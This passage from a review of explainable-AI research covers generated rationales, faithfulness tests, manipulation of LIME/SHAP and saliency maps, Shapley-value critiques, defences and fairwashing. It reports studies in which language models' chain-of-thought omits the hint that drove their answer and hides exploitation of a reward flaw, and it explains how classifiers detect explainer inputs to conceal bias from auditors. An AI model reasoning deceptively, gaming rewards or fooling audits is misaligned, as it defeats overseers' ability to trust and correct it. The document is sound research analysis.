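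Hendricks and colleagues then deliberately gave the generator the wrong label, "painted bunting", a colourful bird, with photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole. It described both birds as having a red belly. The colours it gave the oriole were close to the real ones, so the picture had some influence. But if a classifier mistook a swallow for a bunting, the caption could list a bunting's features as evidence, which would give a user more reason to believe the mistake.

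The generator uses the classifier's internal numbers, so its sentences depend partly on the classifier. But training rewards it for naming features that separate species in general, so it can mention a red eye whether or not the eye affected the classification. Hendricks and colleagues hoped future systems would look deeper into the network and begin to explain its internal mechanism.

### A frog with a player's reasons

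Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, went further and made the lack of a link part of the definition. They define "AI rationalization" as explaining the behaviour of an agent, a program that chooses actions, "as if a human had performed the behavior". They argue that people don't always have full conscious access to their own reasons. When pressed, people come up with plausible ones on the spot, and listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind. A program that did the same would be easy for non-experts to follow, could build rapport, and would be fast enough for people who work alongside it. Ehsan and colleagues would add other methods where people need a more accurate account.

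The researchers tried this on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for any situation and move. They then trained a neural network of the kind used for machine translation to translate the state of the game into the grammar's sentences.

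On three versions of the game, the network's sentences matched the right grammar rule 78%, 69% and 80% of the time. Always giving the most common kind of sentence would have scored 17 to 20%. A match means that the sentence suited the situation and the move, as a player's remark would. The score doesn't measure whether the sentence gave the program's reason.

Next, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves in a version of the game where the viewer supposedly depended on the robots for food. One robot gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed the numerical values of its options. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first and the numerical robot last. Programs of this type choose moves by comparing such values, so participants liked least the output closest to a program's real reasons for moving. One participant felt that the rationalizations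 let them get into the robot's mind.

In the follow-up *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the word "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the old term can suggest making excuses. They dropped the grammar and trained the generator directly on more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players. One version received only the seven-by-seven area around the frog, and the other received the whole board. A group of 128 people rated the rationales for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability. The generated rationales scored higher than randomly picked player remarks and lower than the remarks three researchers had chosen as the best.

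A further 65 people compared the two versions directly, and most preferred the one that used the whole board:

| Question | Area around the frog | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

The videos in these studies showed moves that human players had made, so there was no program whose reasons the sentences could have reported. The ratings therefore measure how well the sentences suit a move. The researchers had also found that a program can learn to play the game well when it sees only a limited area. If they had paired such a program with the whole-board generator, the rationale could have mentioned a distant log that was not in the program's input.

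Participants nevertheless took the longer rationales as evidence of planning. One preferred them from a faulty robot because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". This makes sense only if the text describes the robot's reasoning rather than what a person might have been thinking.

Ehsan and colleagues state clearly that their rationales don't expose the inner workings of a system and may need support from more technical explanations. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, describes its first phase as an existence proof that generating rationales is technically feasible. Their defence is reasonable for a companion robot whose user mainly wants to know what is going on. It is much weaker for the two cases they asked about, failure and surprise, where people want an explanation so they can find the cause. The 2017 paper proposed to test how inaccurate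 rationalizations could become before people lost confidence in them. If people stay confident despite large errors, they can be satisfied with explanations that are false.

### Answer first or reasons first?

Part of the problem with these systems is that the classifier or player decides before the generator starts to write, so the words can't have influenced the decision. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared this order with writing the explanation first.

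The task was natural language inference, in which a model labels whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers paid 6,325 online workers to explain the labels in an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. One pair, labelled a contradiction, was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". A worker explained that holding a stick implies using hands, so the person isn't empty-handed. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of about 10%.

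Models can often guess these labels from superficial clues. For example, the word "sleeping" in the second sentence usually signals a contradiction. A network that saw only the second sentence labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. When Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, fewer than 7 of 100 were correct. A correct explanation is much harder to produce from such clues than a correct label, which is a good reason to ask models for explanations.

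They then built two kinds of system that took both sentences as input. In the first, a classifier picks the label and a generator writes an explanation based on that label. In the second, one network writes an explanation and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
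| Label first, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, then label | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The researchers graded the explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs, so the last column rests on small numbers. They conclude that explaining first costs a little accuracy but gives more reason to trust that a correct label has the right grounds. (They also chose the label-first model for its accuracy on labels alone, which may have hurt its explanations.)

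Explaining first does make the answer depend on the explanation, because the final network receives only the explanation. But this doesn't show how the first network produced it. Camburu and colleagues trained another network to predict the label from human-written explanations, without the two sentences, and it was right 96.83% of the time. People phrase a reason for a contradiction differently from a reason for an entailment. The first network could therefore arrive at "contradiction" by a shortcut and then write an explanation whose phrasing indicates that label. The final network could predict the label from the phrasing, whatever reason the explanation gives.

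Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested explanations written before the answer and after it on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where to put food for a long hike. They called the first kind "reasoning" and the second "rationalization". In the reasoning version, a language model writes a short explanation, and a second model receives the question, the explanation and the options.

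On the validation questions, adding the generated explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. When the researchers replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% of the model without explanations, so the answering model was using the text. On a newer version of the questions, with five options instead of three, the system scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% of a model without explanations. Here the answering model sometimes ignored the explanation. One explanation gave a dresser drawer as the only place to store linens, but the model chose a different answer. It could do this because it also received the question.

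The texts from the two orders were often identical or differed only in word order. Rajani and colleagues showed people only the explanation and the three answer options. With either kind of explanation, people picked the same answer as the model 42% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Human explanations did only a little better, at 52%. A reader couldn't have told from the text which kind had influenced the answer.

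### Better than the human explanations

By 2020, models could write fluent explanations. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used T5, a large Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. The researchers put the word "explain" in front of a film review and trained the model to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The label always came first. The method needed no special architecture, and the same model could give the label alone when the word "explain" was left out.

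The evaluation covered 100 explanations for each of four datasets. Five online raters judged whether each explanation supported its label, and the majority vote determined the result.

| Dataset | Explanations from the model | Explanations by people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 90% | 78% |
| Everyday questions (Rajani's) | 30% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 99% |
| Reading comprehension | 50% | 51% |

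The low scores for everyday questions reflect poor data. For example, one worker explained the answer "printer" with "health complications". On the sentence pairs, however, raters accepted the model's explanations more often than those people wrote.

With only 100 example explanations, the model's output for everyday questions was about as good as with the full set. When the model was trained on explanations for one set of sentence pairs and labels for another, raters accepted 82% of the explanations it wrote for the second set.

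The raters judged whether the sentence supported the label, so they measured plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Narang and colleagues admit that they had improved interpretability only on the surface, and that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". They compare this to people, who can't observe their own decision-making either. Ehsan's group had made the same comparison, but it supports the model's explanations less than it seems to, because we often have other evidence about a colleague's reasons, such as how she decided similar cases, and we discount her account when the two disagree.

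### Words taken from the input

One type of rationale avoids free writing altogether. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola split the model into two parts. A generator reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped, and an encoder has to predict the answer from the kept words alone. The rationale must be short and sufficient, so training penalises wrong answers, long selections and scattered ones, roughly as follows:

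$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{gen}(x)}\Bigl[\,\ell\bigl(\mathrm{enc}(x,z),y\bigr)+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is the text, *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the generator keeps word *t* and 0 otherwise, *y* is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For the review "The acting was truly awful", a good selection might be "truly awful". Nobody has to mark the important words in advance. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a model that reads the full text, while keeping at most 30% of the text in most cases.

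The dropped words can't have influenced the encoder directly, because it never receives them. Among the systems above that write their own sentences, only Camburu's explanation-first models offer a similar guarantee. But Lei's generator processes the full text, and it is trained together with the encoder. The two could therefore learn a code in which the generator keeps "was" for a negative review and "the" for a positive one. The encoder would then answer correctly, but the selected word wouldn't help a reader understand why the review was negative or positive.

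Training is also difficult, because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice and the number of possible selections is huge. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) deals with both problems by training the parts separately. Jain and Wallace wrote it with Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the dispute about attention. They first train a model on full texts and use a score such as its attention weights to choose the most important words. They then extract those words and train a new classifier on them alone. The prediction comes from this second model, so attention doesn't have to explain the first one faithfully. The method does not explain how the first model selects the words or how the second combines them.

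An explanation made only of extracts from the input can't express every reason. Narang and colleagues give the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". To explain why "they" means the government, one has to say that governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the sentence doesn't state.

### Three tests of the link

Researchers have tried to test free-text rationales without relying on how convincing they sound, for instance by looking for contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, took a model's explanation, wrote a statement that contradicts it, and searched for another input that would make the model produce that statement. For example, a model might give the reason "there is a dog in the image" for one answer and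 "there is no dog in the image" for another answer about the same image. They found a significant number of such contradictions in a model that explains its answers about sentence pairs.

A contradiction between a model's explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the explanations or in the model's decisions. In her thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu points out that two inconsistent explanations may both be faithful. The model may really have treated the image as containing a dog in one case and no dog in the other, in which case the fault is in its decisions. The absence of contradictions doesn't show that a model's explanations are good either, since a generator that always produced the same harmless sentence would never contradict itself, yet its explanations would be worthless.

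In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier evaluations for checking only how closely the text resembled human explanations. They asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. But an explanation can contain the answer. Given "The answer is a backpack because people use backpacks on hikes", an observer could predict the output even if the second half were nonsense.

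They therefore sort the explanations into those that give away the output on their own and those that don't, measure the observer's improvement in each group, and average the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\bigl(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\bigr)$$

LAS is the leakage-adjusted score. Each Δ is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the input alone. In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations reveal the output.

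| Explanations | Cases | Right with input only | Right with explanation added | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the output away | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| Don't give it away | 20 | 11 (55%) | 10 (50%) | −5 points |

Over all 100 cases, the observer improves by 27 points. The adjusted score is only 15, because the explanations that didn't reveal the output made the observer slightly worse. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer and checked some of the results with people. One of their methods, which writes the explanation after the answer, scored roughly as well as human explanations.

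Hase and colleagues connect the measure with faithfulness, since it tests explanations against the model's actual behaviour rather than against human text. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about useful but false explanations applies here. A sentence can help an observer predict that a lender's model will refuse an applicant and still be wrong about why. Hase and colleagues also trained generators to score higher on the measure. The scores improved, but this did not settle whether the explanations gave the model's actual reasons.

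Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith looked inside the model in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). They reasoned that if a rationale is faithful, the parts of the network that produce the label and the parts that produce the rationale must be connected, and they tested for this in two ways:

- *Robustness to noise*: they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label stays correct at a level of noise that ruins the rationale, the two probably come from separate processes.
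- *Shared input words*: they worked out which words mattered most for the label and which for the rationale. If the two rest on the same evidence, removing the words that matter for one should also harm the other.

Models built on T5 that produce the label and the rationale together passed both tests, on everyday questions and on sentence pairs. This is the best evidence for free-text rationales from this period, and it counts against the simplest charge, that the text has nothing to do with the answer. The paper claims only that such a connection is necessary for faithfulness. A rationale can depend on the same information as the label without recording how the model reached that label.

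### Chain-of-thought text

Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This resembles Rajani's reasoning version, because the model takes its own text as input when it produces the answer, but it also has the question as input and can reach the answer without relying on the written reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts they arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always "(A)", and in others the user suggested an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning systematically left out the bias and gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

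Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages describe early 2025.

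The experiment can show that an account leaves out a cause, but not that the rest of it is false. The models could also answer the questions without writing much down. On harder problems a model may have to do some of its reasoning in the text, which would make the text more informative. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to use the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

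## Can a biased model be built so that LIME and SHAP miss the bias?

Slack and colleagues ask what a model's owner could hide on purpose. In their scenario, a company wants to use a biased model for parole, bail or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can feed inputs to the model and read its outputs, and they will check it for bias with LIME or SHAP before approving it. The company therefore needs a model that discriminates against real people but whose LIME and SHAP explanations reveal no bias.

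Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP give a model don't resemble real people's records. LIME adds random noise to every feature in a table of data, so a defendant may have 2.6 previous convictions. SHAP fills in values that can give a 19-year-old the record of a 50-year-old man. When Slack and colleagues plotted the COMPAS records together with LIME's altered versions, the two sets were clearly different. A program can therefore learn to detect inputs that come from an explainer.

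### A classifier in two parts

Their adversarial classifier *e* combines two rules:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the biased rule and *ψ* is a harmless one. To choose between them, the company trains a detector. The company takes a sample of real records, makes altered copies as the explainer would, labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", and trains an ordinary classifier on both sets. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees.

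| Data | Size | The biased rule uses only | The harmless rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Race | One or two made-up features unrelated to race |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | One or two made-up features unrelated to race |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | Loan payments as a share of income |

LIME and SHAP correctly rank race or gender first when applied to the biased rule alone. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. After the attack, the coefficient was 0.0 for race and 0.42 for the made-up feature. The next table shows the share of held-out cases in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place.

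| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – |

When there were two harmless features, LIME ranked them first and second for nearly every case, and race came third about as often as any of the remaining features.

The attack on SHAP also made the company's model follow its biased rule less often. The classifiers built to deceive LIME gave the same output as the biased rule for every real case. Those built to deceive SHAP did so for 91% of cases in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime, because the detector sometimes misclassified real records as artificial.

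SHAP is harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. In an invented example, a model with seven features rates a defendant high-risk (1) because of his race, while the harmless rule would rate him low-risk (0). The detector identifies every altered input, so the harmless rule produces the outputs for all of them, which average 0.5. Only the defendant's complete, real record goes to the biased rule. Switching rules changes the output from 0 to 1, and this happens only when SHAP reveals the last of the seven features. Each feature is last equally often, so each, including race, gets a seventh of that change.

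| Feature | Score, one harmless feature | Score, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|
| Each harmless feature | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Race | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Each remaining feature | +0.14 | +0.14 |

Both columns add up to 0.5. In the first, the harmless feature has the largest score, so the attack works. In the second, the two harmless features share the attribution, and race ties with the four remaining features for the largest score.

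The attack's success also depends on the quality of the detector. LIME still detected the use of race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. Changing LIME's settings, or giving SHAP a different number of typical profiles, didn't help the auditor. Switching tools sometimes helped, because classifiers built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP.

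### False saliency maps

Other researchers have manipulated explanations of images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), made barely visible changes to images that altered the explanation a lot but left the network's label the same. Dombrowski and others, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), used such changes to produce almost any explanation map they chose.

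Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) to a model's output never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A gradient map shows only the slope, so two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs can have very different maps.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained the network so that its saliency maps would be false, without altering the pictures. This requires control of the network, whereas anyone who supplies a picture can alter it.

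### Honest models and artificial inputs

Artificial inputs cause problems even when nobody has designed the model to hide bias. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. If an explainer keeps a person's first two values and fills in the third from other people, the result almost always breaks that rule. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output for them reveals little about how it handles real people, but it still affects the explainer's scores.

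One remedy is to fill in only values that fit what the model already knows about the person. This gives a second version of Shapley values. The two versions define the value of knowing a set of features *S* differently:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version averages over people who share the known values *x<sub>S</sub>*. The marginal version keeps those values fixed and averages over everyone's values for the remaining features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their general-purpose program uses a shortcut that amounts to the marginal one.

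Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on the model *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub>, which never reads *x*<sub>2</sub>. In their data, both features are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half, so *x*<sub>2</sub> is always a copy of *x*<sub>1</sub>. These are the expected outputs for a person with two ones:

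| What is known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of *x*<sub>1</sub>** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of *x*<sub>2</sub>** | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed this out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's shortcut, the marginal version, is correct, rather than the conditional version in its definition, because an explanation of a program should show what happens when the program's inputs change.

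Someone looking for discrimination may want the conditional version. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> is a person's neighbourhood and *x*<sub>2</sub> is race, and the two always go together. A lender that refuses loans by neighbourhood also refuses them by race. The marginal version gives race a score of zero, while the conditional version shows the connection. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) counts this ability to reveal hidden dependencies as an advantage of the conditional version. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. An auditor who doesn't know which version her software uses therefore can't tell what a zero for race means.

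Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the marginal version relies on unrealistic inputs and the conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on one another for every possible subset. With the 20 features of the German Credit data, there are more than a million subsets. The conditional scores also depend on which features the auditor includes. The refused loan applicant, for example, had scores of −0.20 for income and −0.30 for missed payments. If a second column records the same missed payments, the conditional scores become −0.23 for income and −0.13 for each of the two columns. Income now ranks first, although the lender treats her the same way as before.

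### Scores that don't answer the question

Kumar and colleagues also question the proof that Shapley values are the only fair way to divide an output. The classical proof needs additivity, meaning that the scores for the sum of two games must equal the sum of the scores for each. This condition suits models that add up their features. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the features always get equal Shapley values. For example, if the model is *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> and a person's values are 10, 1 and 1, each feature scores 3.33.

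Two papers go further and use formal logic. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one rule that guarantees the output and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions of any number of yes-or-no features. These errors are in the exact values, so better sampling won't remove them. But the proofs show only that such functions exist, and *A Refutation* leaves open how common they are. These results matter only to someone who wants importance to mean relevance in this sense.

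Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether scores can answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Their theorems, which a journal published in 2024, cover every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

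SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The problem is easiest to see when the model has a single feature, such as income. SHAP's score for an applicant's income is then the model's output for her minus its average output. Suppose two lenders' models both give her 0.5 and both average 0.4, so her income scores +0.1 in each. Near her income, however, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. The averages still match because the models also differ at incomes far from hers, and those differences offset the ones near her income. She therefore can't tell from the score whether a raise would help.

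Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two kinds of behaviour near the person. They treat the user as someone who must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the scores alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest chances of a correct decision across all the models that fit each hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

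$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the person's value, and that the data used for the average include some cases outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave differently near the person than far from her. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with many distinct values, but not to those with only a few. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a two-valued feature such as gender in the German Credit data.

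The result also concerns the worst case, and training might produce mostly well-behaved models for which the scores are a good guide. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images and computed scores for 20 test cases per network. They found the right answers by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

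People do read the scores that way. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. The scores alone don't support that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the feature of interest and rerunning the model. This takes more computation but directly measures what the user wants to know.

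### When explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all the interviewees said that raw scores from LIME and SHAP aren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

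Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measurements. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. They compared six explainers on four datasets:

- *COMPAS*: for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
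- *News articles*: for most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position.
- *Photographs*: LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is expected. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the first pair disagreed with the second. Gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients also use the feature's value, so both pairs could be right about different things. Krishna and colleagues suggest that model complexity also contributes, because a more complex model is harder for any explainer to describe and each explainer may go wrong in its own way.

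They also showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers disagree less about them. This spares users some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement might also help an auditor, because SHAP should still reveal the bias of a classifier built to fool only LIME. But LIME and SHAP disagree so often about models that weren't built to hide bias that disagreement is weak evidence of deception.

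### Defences

Most defences against Slack's attack try to make the altered inputs more realistic, so that a detector has more trouble distinguishing them from real data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reviews several. Neighborhood SHAP compares a person only with similar people and weakens the attack, but nobody has established whether its scores keep SHAP's guarantees. CLIME, a variant of LIME, relies on rules that experts write by hand and works only on discrete data.

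Carmichael and Scheirer instead look for signs of a second rule. An honest model should answer an altered record much as it answers similar real records. Their auditor collects realistic records of her own, runs the model on them and finds the 15 nearest to each altered record *x*. She then computes

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance to neighbours for which the model gave the same answer as for *x*, and *d*<sub>other</sub> is the distance to neighbours for which it gave a different one. In their experiments each distance is that of the farthest neighbour of its kind. If *d*<sub>same</sub> is 3 and *d*<sub>other</sub> is 1, the score is 0.25. Many low scores among the altered records suggest that the model switches rules. To repair an explanation, the auditor discards the suspicious altered records and generates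 new ones until she has enough.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this detection method on the same three datasets and attacks. It detected every attack without a false alarm, provided the auditor set the threshold correctly. For SHAP this was easy, because honest models scored 0.00 or less and dishonest ones at least 0.12. For LIME it was harder, because an honest COMPAS model scored 0.11 and a dishonest Communities and Crime model 0.12, while repeated runs varied by about 0.01. Carmichael and Scheirer could choose a threshold between the two because they knew which models were dishonest, which a real auditor would not know.

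The repaired explanations mostly returned race or gender to first place. The exception was an attack on LIME in the Communities and Crime data, where race appeared in second place more often but didn't return to first. Carmichael and Scheirer note that realistic records may be expensive to collect. Queries may be expensive too, since some owners charge for access, and a burst of them could alert the owner. Carmichael and Scheirer didn't consider an owner who uses the harmless rule only occasionally, and they cite work by Schneider and others that found occasional manipulation hard to detect.

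Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped the combined score would resist weak detectors, as LIME does, and fail only gradually against strong ones, as SHAP does. They reproduced Slack's COMPAS results almost exactly. The combined score identified race correctly more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and got worse slowly after that.

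The evidence for SHLIME is weak, because Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that they built no attack against SHLIME itself and didn't check how well it explains honest models. SHLIME also multiplies the LIME and SHAP scores, so an attack that drives either score to zero makes the product zero. Two negative scores give a positive product. In the loan example, LIME gave the missed payments −0.34 and SHAP gave them −0.30, so SHLIME would give them +0.10, as if they had helped the applicant. Chauhan and colleagues write that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, which is not true in general.

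### How realistic is the threat?

The attack is easy to build with a sample of real records, a standard classifier and code that Slack and colleagues have published. However, the model's owner has to guess which explainer the auditor will use, and the auditor must see only the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who could read the program might well find the detector.

Slack's biased rules are also easy to catch without an explainer. Their COMPAS rule rates every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so anyone with a list of real decisions could see the bias by comparing the two groups. An auditor could also take a real record, change only the race and run the model again, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A record with one plausible change looks far more realistic than LIME's noisy versions, so the detector would probably classify it as real and the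 model would apply the biased rule. The attack is more dangerous when the auditor has no real decisions to compare, or when the bias is too subtle to show up in a simple comparison. Slack and colleagues didn't test subtler biases.

All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which show that a model's owner could hide a bias this way but not that any owner has done so. Slack and colleagues built their own discriminatory classifiers, and ACME, the dishonest company in Carmichael and Scheirer's scenario, is invented. An owner could more simply leave an unfair model as it is and pick a surrogate that makes it look fair.

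## What is fairwashing, and can an auditor detect it?

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues described how a company can make a biased model look fair without changing it. When someone asks for an explanation, the company fits many simple surrogate models to its black box and presents one that imitates the black box well but treats people more equally. The researchers define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

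Suppose a lender's black box approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 30 percentage points. The lender finds a short set of rules that refuses ten of the approved men, approves ten of the refused women and otherwise agrees with the black box. The rules approve 50 men and 40 women, a gap of only 10 points. Their fidelity is 90%, because they match the black box on 180 of the 200 people. An auditor who saw only the rules and the fidelity figure would think the lender much fairer than it is.

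When the two groups are the same size, each point of fidelity the lender gives up can hide two points of the gap. Each point can hide more when one group is a small minority. If the applicants were 180 men and 20 women, with the same approval rates, the black box would approve 108 men and six women. Rules that approved four more women would cut the gap to 10 points and still have a fidelity of 98%.

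### How LaundryML finds a surrogate

Aïvodji and his colleagues call the search for such a surrogate "rationalization", but they use the word differently from Ehsan and Rajani. In *model rationalization*, the company gives one surrogate to everyone who has demanded an explanation (the "suing group"). In *outcome rationalization*, it gives one person a surrogate that has to describe the model only for people similar to her.

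Their program, LaundryML, does both. Its surrogates are rule lists, which are series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. It searches for lists that make this sum small:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

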